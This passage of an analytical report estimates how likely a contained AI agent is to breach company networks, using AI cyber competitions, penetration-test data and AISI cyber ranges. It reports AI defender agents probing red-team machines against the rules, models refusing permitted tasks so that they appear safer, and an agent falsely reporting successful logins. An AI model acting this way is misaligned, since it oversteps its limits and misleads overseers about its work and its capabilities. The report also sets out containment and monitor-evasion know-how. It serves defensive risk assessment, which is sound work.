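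Repeated attempts on the same network help distinguish luck from a step, because luck produces a mix of successes and failures, whereas with a step the attempts all succeed or all fail. The OpenAI models' all-or-nothing results on AISI's harder network look more like a step.

The steepness of the curve therefore needs to be measured too, which requires testing attackers of at least two skill levels on the same network. If equally skilled attackers succeed 10% of the time and attackers with a 200-point lead succeed about 26% of the time, the Elo formula fits. If the second group succeeds 90% of the time, each point of skill shifts the odds as much as almost four points would under the formula, and a defender who relied on the 382-point role advantage would have badly underestimated the risk.

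## Taking win rates from competitions with live opponents

Measuring how steeply the odds change with skill requires attackers of several skill levels and defenders who respond to them. CyberArena, an attack-defence competition for AI agents, has both. Researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz, UC Santa Barbara and other institutions designed it and published their results in October 2026. According to 机器之心, twelve agents, each a language model paired with the software that runs it, played 466 valid matches.

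Contests of this kind between machines are at least ten years old. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in August 2016. Seven computer systems competed without human operators. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, attack its opponents and repair its own software without breaking it.

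### How CyberArena scores a match

Two agents play three 20-minute rounds in the usual attack-defence format. At the start of each round, the platform plants new targets and cancels flags captured in the previous round. Repairs carry over, so an attack that worked in round one may fail in round two. An agent can rewrite its service's code or restart it, but it loses points if the service stops working.

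The researchers drew 14 of the 40 challenges from older attack-defence competitions for people and 26 from publicly known flaws in real open-source software. They preferred flaws that criminals had already exploited or that someone had publicly shown to be exploitable. AI agents prepared the challenges and checked that the known attack worked on the flawed version and failed on a repaired one. The researchers then reviewed the challenges by hand.

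Capturing flags, holding one's own and staying available carry equal marks, and the marks for capturing and holding offset each other. Suppose two equally skilled agents each capture a flag in 10% of rounds. Each earns 10% of the capture marks and, because its opponent fails in 90% of rounds, 90% of the holding marks. If each captures a flag in 90% of rounds instead, each earns 90% of the capture marks and 10% of the holding marks. With full availability, both agents score 66.7 out of 100 in either case. The average score therefore doesn't show whether a contest had hardly any breaches or a breach in nearly every round.

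### Win rates and rating gaps

| Agent | Score | Matches won | Rating above its typical opponent | Cost per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 78.6 | 83% | 275 points | $17.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 73.8 | 86% | 315 points | $30.60 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 68.5 | at most 59% | at most 63 points | $4.70 |
| The other nine | 56.3–67.1 | at most 59% | at most 63 points | – |

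The Elo formula converts each win rate into the rating shown in the table. On these figures, the two leaders are roughly 210 to 250 points ahead of the best of the rest and would beat it in about four matches out of five. These gaps are approximate for several reasons.

Each agent faced a different mix of strong and weak opponents. After 48 calibration matches, the researchers ran the contest in batches of 24 and picked the pairings they expected to be most informative, which is an efficient way to rank twelve agents without playing every pairing many times. Claude Opus 5 joined only in the 18th of 22 batches, so its win rate also comes from fewer matches.

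Averaging over opponents also shrinks the estimated skill gap. Suppose an agent plays half its matches against an equal and half against an opponent 600 points weaker. It wins 50% of the first group and 97% of the second, or 73% overall. The formula converts 73% into a lead of about 177 points, although the agent's average lead is 300.

The estimated skill gap also depends on how draws are counted. In eight direct matches against GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 won three, lost two and drew three. Counting draws as half a win puts Opus 5 44 points ahead, leaving them out puts it 70 points ahead, and counting them as losses puts it 89 points behind. Eight matches are too few to choose between these estimates, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two leaders (p = 0.41).

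To handle the uneven schedule, the researchers' main ranking uses a statistical model with three abilities per agent, one each for attack, defence and availability. The model also allows for the difficulty of the challenge, the type of flaw, the round and the result of the previous round. As a check, they fitted the simpler Bradley–Terry model, which has one strength per agent. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.85 on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between orderings. For twelve agents, that means about five of the 66 pairs are in a different order, including the top two. A single rating per agent is therefore good enough for saying which agents are better overall, but less useful for estimating a breach rate, which depends on one agent's attack and another's defence.

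### From winning a match to capturing a flag

The most useful CyberArena numbers for containment compare agents' results in matches with their results against undefended targets. With two tries at each challenge and nobody defending, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 all solved the same 30 of the 40 challenges. In matches on those 30 challenges, the rate at which each agent captured the flag had fallen by the third round to 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 37% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 35% for GLM-5.3.

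The defender caused only part of the fall. An agent in a match has 20 minutes per round and must also protect its own service, while an agent working alone can concentrate on the attack. Some of the 30 solo successes were probably also lucky, so the same agents might miss a few of those challenges on a second undefended run. A control in which the opponent attacks but never repairs anything would separate these effects. The fall is still large, and it is in line with the effect of adding AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

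These capture rates also give a rough estimate of role advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.0, well within the group behind the leaders, so its typical opponent was probably close to its own level. Its 37% capture rate corresponds to a defender's advantage of 92 points. The same calculation for GLM-5.3, which was slightly stronger overall, gives 108 points. *Cybersecurity AI* had 23 equal-skill matches, which gave 162 points for initial access, with an interval that includes both figures. By round three, when the flaw is known and the defender has had time to repair it, defending looks somewhat easier than attacking.

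GPT-5.6 Sol's results can be used to test whether a rating gap from match results predicts the outcome of a single attack. By match wins, it leads Claude Opus 4.8 by at least 212 points. A gain of 212 points should raise an attacker's capture rate from 37% to 67%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 52%, which corresponds to a lead of only 106 points. Its true lead in attack may be even smaller, because it was the fastest of the twelve at repairing its service and never had to play against itself.

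A match magnifies small advantages because it combines several rounds and several tasks. An agent that wins 60% of single rounds wins 65% of best-of-three contests, which turns a 70-point rating lead into a 106-point one. The lead grows further if the agent is better at defence as well as attack. Applying a gap from a league table of matches to a single attempt therefore tends to overestimate how much a stronger attacker gains, by about a factor of two in CyberArena.

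### Attack skill, defence skill and speed

Across the twelve agents, attack and defence ability had a correlation of 0.85, so agents that attacked well usually defended well too. With only twelve agents, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.96, and even that range assumes the agents are independent, although several come from the same model family. Outside cryptography, the link was weaker for individual types of flaw, and an agent that was especially good at attacking one type was not necessarily good at defending against it.

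A high correlation is bad news for a company hoping to use a cheap model as a monitor, because it suggests that a model too weak to attack well will also defend poorly. A benchmark with newer models gives a more mixed picture. Yang and Karbasi (2026), in *Sec-ACE*, released an open set of security tasks from Cisco that covers attack, investigation and repair. 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026) gives results for 28 models, and different models lead in different tasks:

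- GPT-6 Cyber came first in puzzles (78.9%) and in attacks on live but undefended targets (86.9%).
- Claude Opus 5.5 came first in investigating attacks (76.6%).
- Claude Fable 5.1 came first in repairing flaws (74.7%).

Part of this apparent specialisation comes from models refusing to attack. 商傳媒 reports that some of the models that refused attack tasks were among the best investigators. A refusal counts as a failed attack, so such a model can look like a pure defender even if it is skilled at attacking. When the model is the agent under containment, the estimate is meant to show what would happen if it tried to get out, and a score lowered by refusals will make it look safer than it is.

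CyberArena's best defender, GPT-5.6 Sol, stood out for speed. Its median time to first repair in round one was 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other agents. In one match against Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol captured its opponent's flag after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service after 1.2. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two related ones, arguably the better analysis, but held all three repairs for a single update at 18.9 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 captured nothing in the match, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored in every round.

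A capture after 42 seconds is also faster than any of the median repair times, including GPT-5.6 Sol's own. A defender that starts looking for flaws only after the attack begins may lose the first flag, however skilled it is. Companies therefore have a reason to fix known flaws before the agent starts work, since a monitor that needs a person's approval will usually take longer than two minutes to act.

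After losing a flag in one round, GPT-5.6 Sol lost one again in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the other agents. Some of that difference may be due to the opponents they faced. A strong attacker is more likely to win each round, so repeated losses do not prove that the defender failed to learn. Comparing these rates with how often an agent lost a round to the same opponent after holding the previous one would show how much an earlier breach adds to the risk.

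An agent's cost was a poor predictor of its rank. Claude Opus 5 cost 73% more per match than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored lower, and GLM-5.3 came third at about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's cost. Newer models scored higher than older ones when run with the same surrounding software. Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 6.5 points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

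### Smaller matches and a misleading comparison

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, from Alias Robotics, includes a smaller set of AI matches. Each match lasted 20 minutes, and each team had one attacking and one defending agent. The matches ran on ten machines that the company had built. The benchmark also covers ordinary puzzles and multiple-choice questions about security.

| Model | Won | Drawn | Lost |
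|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| alias1 (Alias Robotics) | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The figures for alias1 are exactly the average of the other two rows with wins and losses swapped. This would happen if GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had each played alias1 once on every machine and never played each other. If so, GPT-5's lead over alias1 comes from four wins, four draws and two losses. GPT-5 would have won 67% of the decisive matches, with a 95% interval from 22% to 96%, so it could easily be the weaker of the two.

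*CAIBench* compares these results with the models' scores of about 70% on security knowledge, and treats "20-40% success" in the matches as a sharp fall in performance. The comparison doesn't work because only one team can win a match. The two teams' win rates therefore can't average more than 50%, however good the teams are, and frequent draws push the average lower. Two perfect defenders would draw every match and have a success rate of zero. Models may well be worse at applying security knowledge than at recalling it, but a win rate can't measure that difference.

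The benchmark has better evidence that the software around a model matters. In a separate set of matches on two of the easiest machines, each team used its own developer's software. Results ranged from 30% wins and 20% losses for alias1 to 100% losses for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. An attacker's rating therefore applies to the model and its tools together, and a company that gives its agent better tools needs a new estimate. Alias Robotics built the machines and one of the contestants, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. All of these models are also more than a year old.

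### Professional attackers against students and AI

CyberArena's agents attack and defend with equal resources. In the US collegiate cyber defence competitions, professionals attack and students defend, so the two sides differ in experience as well as role. The students have to keep a simulated company's services running and complete business tasks from the organisers, and both count towards the final score.

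Claude has competed as a blue team since 2025. Anthropic reports the 2025 results. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) describes the 2026 Western regional from the red team's side, and The Star covers the 2026 national final.

| Contest | AI team's place | Teams it beat | How its conditions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 of 27 | The red team attacked it less |
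| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 of 8 | It had no physical devices to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 of 8 | It had no control panel, thermal printer or camera |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 of 10 | It used up to 32 agents against teams of eight students |

The AI team rose only one place in the Western regional between 2025 and 2026, but this is weak evidence that Claude's defence barely improved. The students were different in the two years, and in 2026 Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude usage. Members of the red team used Claude too. A team can improve a great deal without rising in the ranking if the other teams and the red team also have better tools.

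A team's rank also depends on both security and office work. In March 2026 the AI team consisted of 30 to 40 Claude agents. According to qweary, it had worse service uptime than most student teams and lost more points to the red team. It recovered points by answering more business requests than, by qweary's estimate, all the other teams combined, although the judges rejected more than half of its answers as nonsensical, invented or incomplete. Fifth place therefore overstates how well it kept intruders out. Anthropic reports more favourably on the 2025 contests, saying that Claude kept its services running through attacks that hit human teams harder. Anthropic sells Claude, and qweary was trying to beat it, so each had a reason to notice different things.

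Final places don't give a breach rate, but qweary's account includes some outcomes. One experienced member of the red team got into the router of every blue team, nine out of nine. If the breaches were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate as low as 66%. But the routers were parts of near-identical networks, so the nine breaches are closer to one observation than to nine. Two days also gives professional attackers so much time that whether they ever got in doesn't separate good defenders from bad ones. The time until the first breach, or the number of hours an intruder kept access, would separate them better.

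The number of findings a red team submits doesn't measure breaches either. Before building an AI tool to submit findings, qweary submitted five to ten in a whole event. With the tool, qweary submitted more than 30 on the first day of the regional. The organisers then told the red team to submit only findings that were new, creative or especially damaging. The red team's leader also raised and lowered the pressure on particular teams. This is to be expected in an event meant to teach students, but a containment test needs attackers who try equally hard throughout.

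The effort attackers can spend on each defending team also varies widely between events. The 2026 regional had about 30 attackers over two days for nine blue teams, or more than three per team. An earlier event that season had 8 to 12 attackers for 45 blue teams, or about one for every four or five teams. The attackers at the regional could therefore spend at least twelve times as much effort on each team. A difference in breach rates between the two events would reflect staffing more than skill.

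UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* describes the national final as a virtual event. qweary, who also attacked there, recalls roughly 30 attackers and being assigned to one of the strongest student teams. If different attackers face different defenders, a team's losses also depend partly on which attackers it drew. A fair comparison would rotate the attackers or assign them at random.

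Two incidents at the regional are relevant to using an AI defender. The AI team wrongly concluded that intruders had taken over some of its services and began shutting them down, and many were slow to recover. Its agents also started probing the red team's computers, which the rules forbid. qweary noticed and complained, and the organisers had to step in. This was a small containment failure by the defending agents, and the people they were probing spotted it. A company that adds an AI monitor with the power to act therefore has to keep the monitor within limits, as well as the AI it watches.

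### Human teams with AI help

An AI agent's lead over people can change during a single contest. In a March 2025 event run by Hack The Box, Anthropic found that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes of working time. Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges but finished 30th of 161 teams, partly because a researcher started it 32 minutes late. It would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Help Net Security reports a similar pattern in a more recent Hack The Box comparison, where teams with AI help solved challenges faster but the best human team completed more of them.

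If AI help mostly speeds up work that many people can already do, it should raise a weak team's total more than a strong team's. Claude's results in March 2025 support this. It solved 19 of 20 challenges, and only about 14% of the human teams solved the one it missed. A strong team would have solved most of the 19 unaided, while a beginner would have gained a lot from Claude. But weak teams may still gain less than experienced ones in practice, because using AI well is also a skill. Four of the eight student volunteers on the red team at the 2026 regional used qweary's tool, and qweary thought it made an immense difference to their output. The students also struggled to redirect it when it went wrong, and some fell back on less effective actions.

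The difficulty of the challenges has an even larger effect on the apparent skill gap. Between March and April 2025, Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF or the qualifier for DEF CON, two of the hardest contests for experts. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so its results can't distinguish Claude from a complete beginner. In PicoCTF, 3,927 teams never solved a challenge, which inflates Claude's rank. Among the teams that solved at least one, Claude was in the top 4.5% instead of the top 3%.

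These results are old, and current models are far more capable, but the length of a contest still affects who does well. A 20-minute round favours fast attackers, while a two-day event gives slower but more thorough ones time to catch up. An agent with weeks of access to a company's network would have time for both quick attacks and slower, more thorough ones.

### Turning a capture rate into a breach rate

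Scores and match wins measure how contestants compare with each other. The capture rate on challenges that an attacker could solve without a defender is more relevant to containment, because it estimates the share of otherwise successful attacks that get through a live defence. Multiplying this rate by the agent's success rate with no defender gives a rough breach rate.

In the payroll example, the agent read a salary record in 60 of 100 attempts with the monitor off. If the company had not tested with the monitor on, it could use CyberArena's round-three rates of 35% to 52%, which would give a breach rate of 21% to 31%. The example's invented monitor let through 6% of attempts, or one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so it was much more effective than CyberArena's defenders.

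One reason to expect such a difference is that a CyberArena agent mostly protects itself by repairing flaws, whereas a monitor can leave the flaw in place and stop the agent it is watching. CyberArena also doesn't remove an attacker whose attempt fails, so the capture rate estimates *s* for an attacker who never gets caught, and the platform has no equivalent of the catch rate, *c*. A monitor that reliably shuts down a suspicious agent could do much better than these defenders, while one that only writes reports for someone to read the next morning could do much worse.

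Time can raise or lower the estimated breach rate. Repairs accumulate over CyberArena's three rounds while the supply of flaws stays fixed, so the last round favours the defender, and a company that has fixed nothing should expect a higher breach rate on the first attempt. A real network also keeps whatever an earlier attacker left behind, but each new match starts from a clean copy, so an hour of matches can't capture that accumulation. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money.

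The largest uncertainty is whether the company's network contains a flaw the agent can exploit. Every CyberArena challenge has a known exploitable flaw, but a real network may not. Suppose the company has not run the test with the monitor off and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent could get to the salary records if nobody defended them. With CyberArena's capture rates, an attacker like Claude Opus 4.8 would then have a 7% chance of a breach, and one like GPT-5.6 Sol a 10% chance. If the chance of an exploitable flaw could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 3% to 26%. This uncertainty about the network changes the breach rate by a factor of ten, compared with 1.4 for switching between the two attackers.

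## Taking breach rates from penetration tests and simulated networks

A large penetration-testing company sends similar staff to thousands of targets, so its results differ mostly because the targets differ. In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, testers run different AI models against the same target. Penetration tests therefore help estimate how much breach rates vary between networks, and cyber ranges help estimate how much they change with a more capable agent.

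### Similar attackers, different targets

CyberCX (2026), an Accenture-owned security company in Australia and New Zealand, published results from more than 7,500 engagements for over 1,400 customers between 2023 and 2025. In 2025, 29% of its assessments produced at least one *severe finding*, down from 33% in 2023. The rate varied much more by type of test than by year. Some of the figures below come from *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), an outside summary of the results, and from the website Shadow AI Watch.

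| What the testers attacked | Tests with a severe finding |
|---|---|
| External network (from the internet) | 22.3% |
| Web application | 26% |
| AI application | 50% |
| Internal network (from inside) | 71% |
| Employees, by deception (social engineering) | 77% |
| Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions | 78% |

The external rate was down from about 28% in earlier years. That fall would be statistically significant if CyberCX ran at least 400 external tests a year, which is plausible since it runs about 2,500 engagements of all kinds. Internal networks showed no similar improvement.

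A contained agent already works inside the network, so the internal and Active Directory rates are the relevant ones, and the fall in the external rate is not reassuring. Moving the testers from outside to inside is equivalent to raising their rating by about 370 points, more than the lead CyberArena's two best agents had over the rest.

The social engineering rate is higher than the chance of fooling any one employee, because testers usually contact many employees and need only one to fall for the deception. If a test reached 50 people who each decided independently, a 77% rate would mean that each person had about a 3% chance of being fooled. An agent that can email staff can also try many people, so a containment test should specify whether persuading an employee to grant access counts as part of an attempt.

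### From a severe finding to a breach

CyberCX calls a finding severe if a real attacker who found the flaw first could have hacked the organisation. A severe finding is therefore a judgement that a breach was possible. To cause one, an attacker would still have to exploit the flaw, get from there to the protected asset, and do both before anyone intervened. Some severe findings could never lead to a breach of confidential data. For example, tests that try to overwhelm a service with traffic have an even higher rate of severe findings than social engineering tests, although the attacker obtains nothing.

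A test with no severe findings doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Testers have limited time and stay within the agreed scope, and a patient attacker can sometimes combine several minor flaws. CyberCX recorded more than 70,000 findings, or about nine per engagement, and most engagements had no severe ones, so most of the findings were individually minor.

Client selection can bias the rate in either direction. Organisations that pay for testing probably take security more seriously than average, and the average CyberCX customer bought about five engagements, so many could have fixed problems found earlier. But a company may also order a test because it has just built something new or already suspects a problem. New and hurried projects could explain part of the high rate for AI applications.

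Changes in the kinds of tests clients order can also look like changes in security. If 9% of all engagements switched from internal networks to web applications, the overall rate would fall by about four percentage points even if no system became safer. That is as large as the fall from 33% to 29%.

CyberCX also sells the tests and decides which findings are severe. It may have an incentive to overstate severity, because a client may be dissatisfied with a test that finds nothing. Its press release also rounds 29% up to "one in three". The incentive matters less when comparing types of test, because it was much the same for all of them.

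If the payroll company has never tested its own network, it could start from the 71% rate for internal tests and estimate what fraction of severe findings would let the agent read a salary record. If that fraction were one in four (an invented figure), the chance of a usable flaw would be about 18%, close to the 20% assumed earlier. Applying CyberArena's capture rates would then give a breach rate of 6% to 9%.

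The one-in-four figure is the weakest part of that calculation, but the company can replace it with a measurement by asking its testers to try to get the salary records and report whether they succeeded, instead of listing every flaw they see. CyberCX's *adversary simulations*, which imitate a real attacker and help clients measure how well they detect and respond, doubled in number. Counts of these exercises' outcomes would be more useful for containment than counts of findings, because they could provide both *s* and *c*.

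### AI agents and professionals on one real network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) kept the target fixed and varied the attacker. Ten professionals and several AI agents tested a large university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a student-level account and $2,000, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same kind of computer as the professionals.

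The researchers also built their own agent software, ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs others and a separate component checks their findings. They ran it once with GPT-5 alone and once with a mix of models from several companies. Each run lasted 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

| Contestant | Place (of 15) | Score | Findings submitted | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
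| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11th | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| Lowest-placed professional | 13th | 25.4 | 3 | 100% |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14th | 23.6 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15th | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

The ranking leaves out three agents that found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although the same models did not refuse when run inside ARTEMIS. Incalmo stalled early.

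The scores combine how serious each flaw was with how hard it was to find and exploit. Lin and colleagues rewarded difficulty because they wanted to measure skill. A company has less reason to care about difficulty, since a flaw that is easy to exploit does as much damage as one that is hard to exploit. If the scores had counted only severity, the winner and the professional in fourth place would have swapped places, and ARTEMIS with mixed models would still have been second.

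The score also does not show the result closest to a breach rate. All ten professionals, including the one who scored 25.4, found at least one critical flaw that would give an attacker control of a machine. If the defenders had to keep attackers from controlling any machine on the network, even the weakest professional had found a way to beat them. With 8,000 machines to choose from, all ten succeeded despite large differences in skill. Those differences would matter more if a breach meant reaching one particular, well-protected server.

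Together, the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none found more than 13, and most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people. A single ten-hour test of that network would have missed at least 73% of those flaws. This is a strong reason not to treat one clean test as evidence that an agent has no way out.

ARTEMIS could exploit some flaws that it had failed to notice on its own. The researchers picked four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave it hints of varying detail and up to two hours per trial. It found each flaw in at least one trial. An agent that works on a company's network for months may come across such hints during its ordinary work, so a short test on an unfamiliar network could underestimate what it can do.

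The agents reported false positives much more often than the professionals did. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of 22 for the two ARTEMIS runs (68%). ARTEMIS sometimes reported that it had logged in when the login had failed. Testers should therefore confirm each breach from the target's own records, because relying on the agent's account could inflate the rate.

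The paper's summary compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. On these results, an agent of that generation could be much cheaper than a professional or as good as a strong one, but not both.

The software around the model mattered more on the real network than the puzzle scores suggested. GPT-5 came seventh with ARTEMIS, 11th with Codex and last with CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of puzzle-competition challenges, it had scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference too small to mean much. Some of the gap on the real network came from how long each agent kept working. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, yet scored almost as much as the professional just above it, who had far more time.

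These models date from 2025, and each agent ran only once, so the exact rankings have little value now. The study also gives no catch rate, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it at any time. None of the agents went outside the permitted systems.

### Partial progress on The Last Ones

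A live network changes as its owners repair it, and the university fixed the flaws the study found. Cyber ranges avoid this problem because testers can restore the same network for every run. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the range's 32 steps, so a tester could calculate a separate rate for each stage of intrusion.

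Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Results for later models come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
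| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the breach rate. The 95% interval is 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the newer version of Mythos Preview might have done better by chance (p = 0.37).

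Recording how far each attempt got is useful even when every attempt fails, because the average number of steps provides information that the breach rate doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 never reached the database, but it got halfway on average. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46%. Both predictions are higher than the observed rates, as one would expect if a few difficult steps stop most runs. Even so, a company that did this calculation would have had reason not to treat Opus 4.6's zero breach rate as a sign of safety.

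The rates also depend on the limit of 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, and AISI expects that a higher limit would have improved its results. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and at these prices an attacker could afford many attempts.

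Open-weight models are also well suited to being monitors, because a company can run them privately and cheaply. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best ones trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI based the newer estimate on 70 tasks that each test a specific skill. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few ranges.

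A lag in months can make the difference in breach rates look smaller than it is. GLM-5.2 matched a model that had never finished The Last Ones, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both already available, had finished it several times. A seven-month lag therefore meant the difference between no breaches and a breach in at least a fifth of runs. A monitor seven months behind the agent could predate a similar jump in breach rates.

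### All or nothing on Zero Energy

AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's head had expected it to resist the models for much longer. The run counts below come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the times come from Constantin.

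| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Those figures, which several headlines used, describe the best of 12 runs.

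The two successful models have the same breach rate only because the attempts were long. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in fewer than half. Under the payroll example's limit of eight hours and $50, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would have been between 1 in 12 and 6 in 12. A company that can cut off its agent after a working day and erase anything it left behind therefore faces a much lower rate than one whose agent runs all week.

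A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. This makes the result less useful for studying break-ins from the internet and more useful for studying containment, although a company's AI agent would normally have working accounts too. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

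The network had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to alerts. The 100% rate is therefore comparable to the payroll test with the monitor off, and we can't tell from it whether the models would have avoided detection. Adding AI defenders cut attackers' success sharply in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, though the models there were much weaker. Zero Energy also has no cloud systems or real users and is smaller than most company networks, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

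Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of 74% to 100% for the breach rate on this network. The runs are much weaker evidence about other well-defended networks, because they all used the same machines with the same flaws.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures need the same caution. AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, and a run of failures can't rule out a modest true success rate. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model did succeed on other targets. It solved seven of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, and 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set that included real systems. A company that saw only its failures on Zero Energy could easily have greatly underestimated its ability as an attacker.

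### Estimating the rate for the next model

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design* reports that AISI had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Even at the faster pace, capability would have grown by about 80% between July and November. A forecaster could not have predicted from that growth rate that the breach rate on one network would rise from 0% to 100%.

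Tests of separate skills gave little warning either. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. Small gains like these multiply over a long attack. If an attack needs 32 successful actions in a row and each works 94% of the time, the attack succeeds only 14% of the time. Raising the 94% to nearly 100% makes success almost certain. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, but it shows how a breach rate can jump when the underlying skills improve gradually.

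The error can be large. Suppose a company's current agent has a true breach rate of 5% on its network, and the staff estimate the next model's rate from The Last Ones. The newer version of Mythos Preview raised the rate there from 30% to 60%, a gain of about 220 rating points. The staff add 220 points to their own agent's rating and forecast a breach rate of 16%. But if the next model does what GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, the true rate will be close to 100%.

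Choosing a steeper curve would not fully solve the problem. Even if the true rates were 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra, figures chosen to make the jump look small, the gain would be more than 420 points. If GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessors had all failed, the staff could not have learned the size of that gain from their results, because almost any curve fits a row of zeros.

Such jumps do not always happen. Progress on The Last Ones was more gradual, with the newer models finishing some runs and failing others. There is also a selection effect, because AISI meant Zero Energy to stay challenging for some time. Its breach rate was therefore likely to start near zero, which left room for a large jump. A typical company did not design its network to withstand the latest models. Its agent may already be able to get out, or may still be several generations away from doing so. GPT-6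 Astra still had limits elsewhere, since Irregular found no successful attacks on what it calls fully hardened targets.

It therefore makes sense to forecast with two possibilities instead of one curve. The staff might think there is a 30% chance that the next model can reliably get through their network, and that otherwise its breach rate will stay near 5%. The combined estimate is about 34%, twice the forecast from the smooth curve. The 30% is a guess, but stating it lets others dispute the main uncertainty directly. Once the new model is available, the staff should not substitute a result for the previous model. They can test the new one on a copy of their network, without the monitor, before giving it access to the real network.

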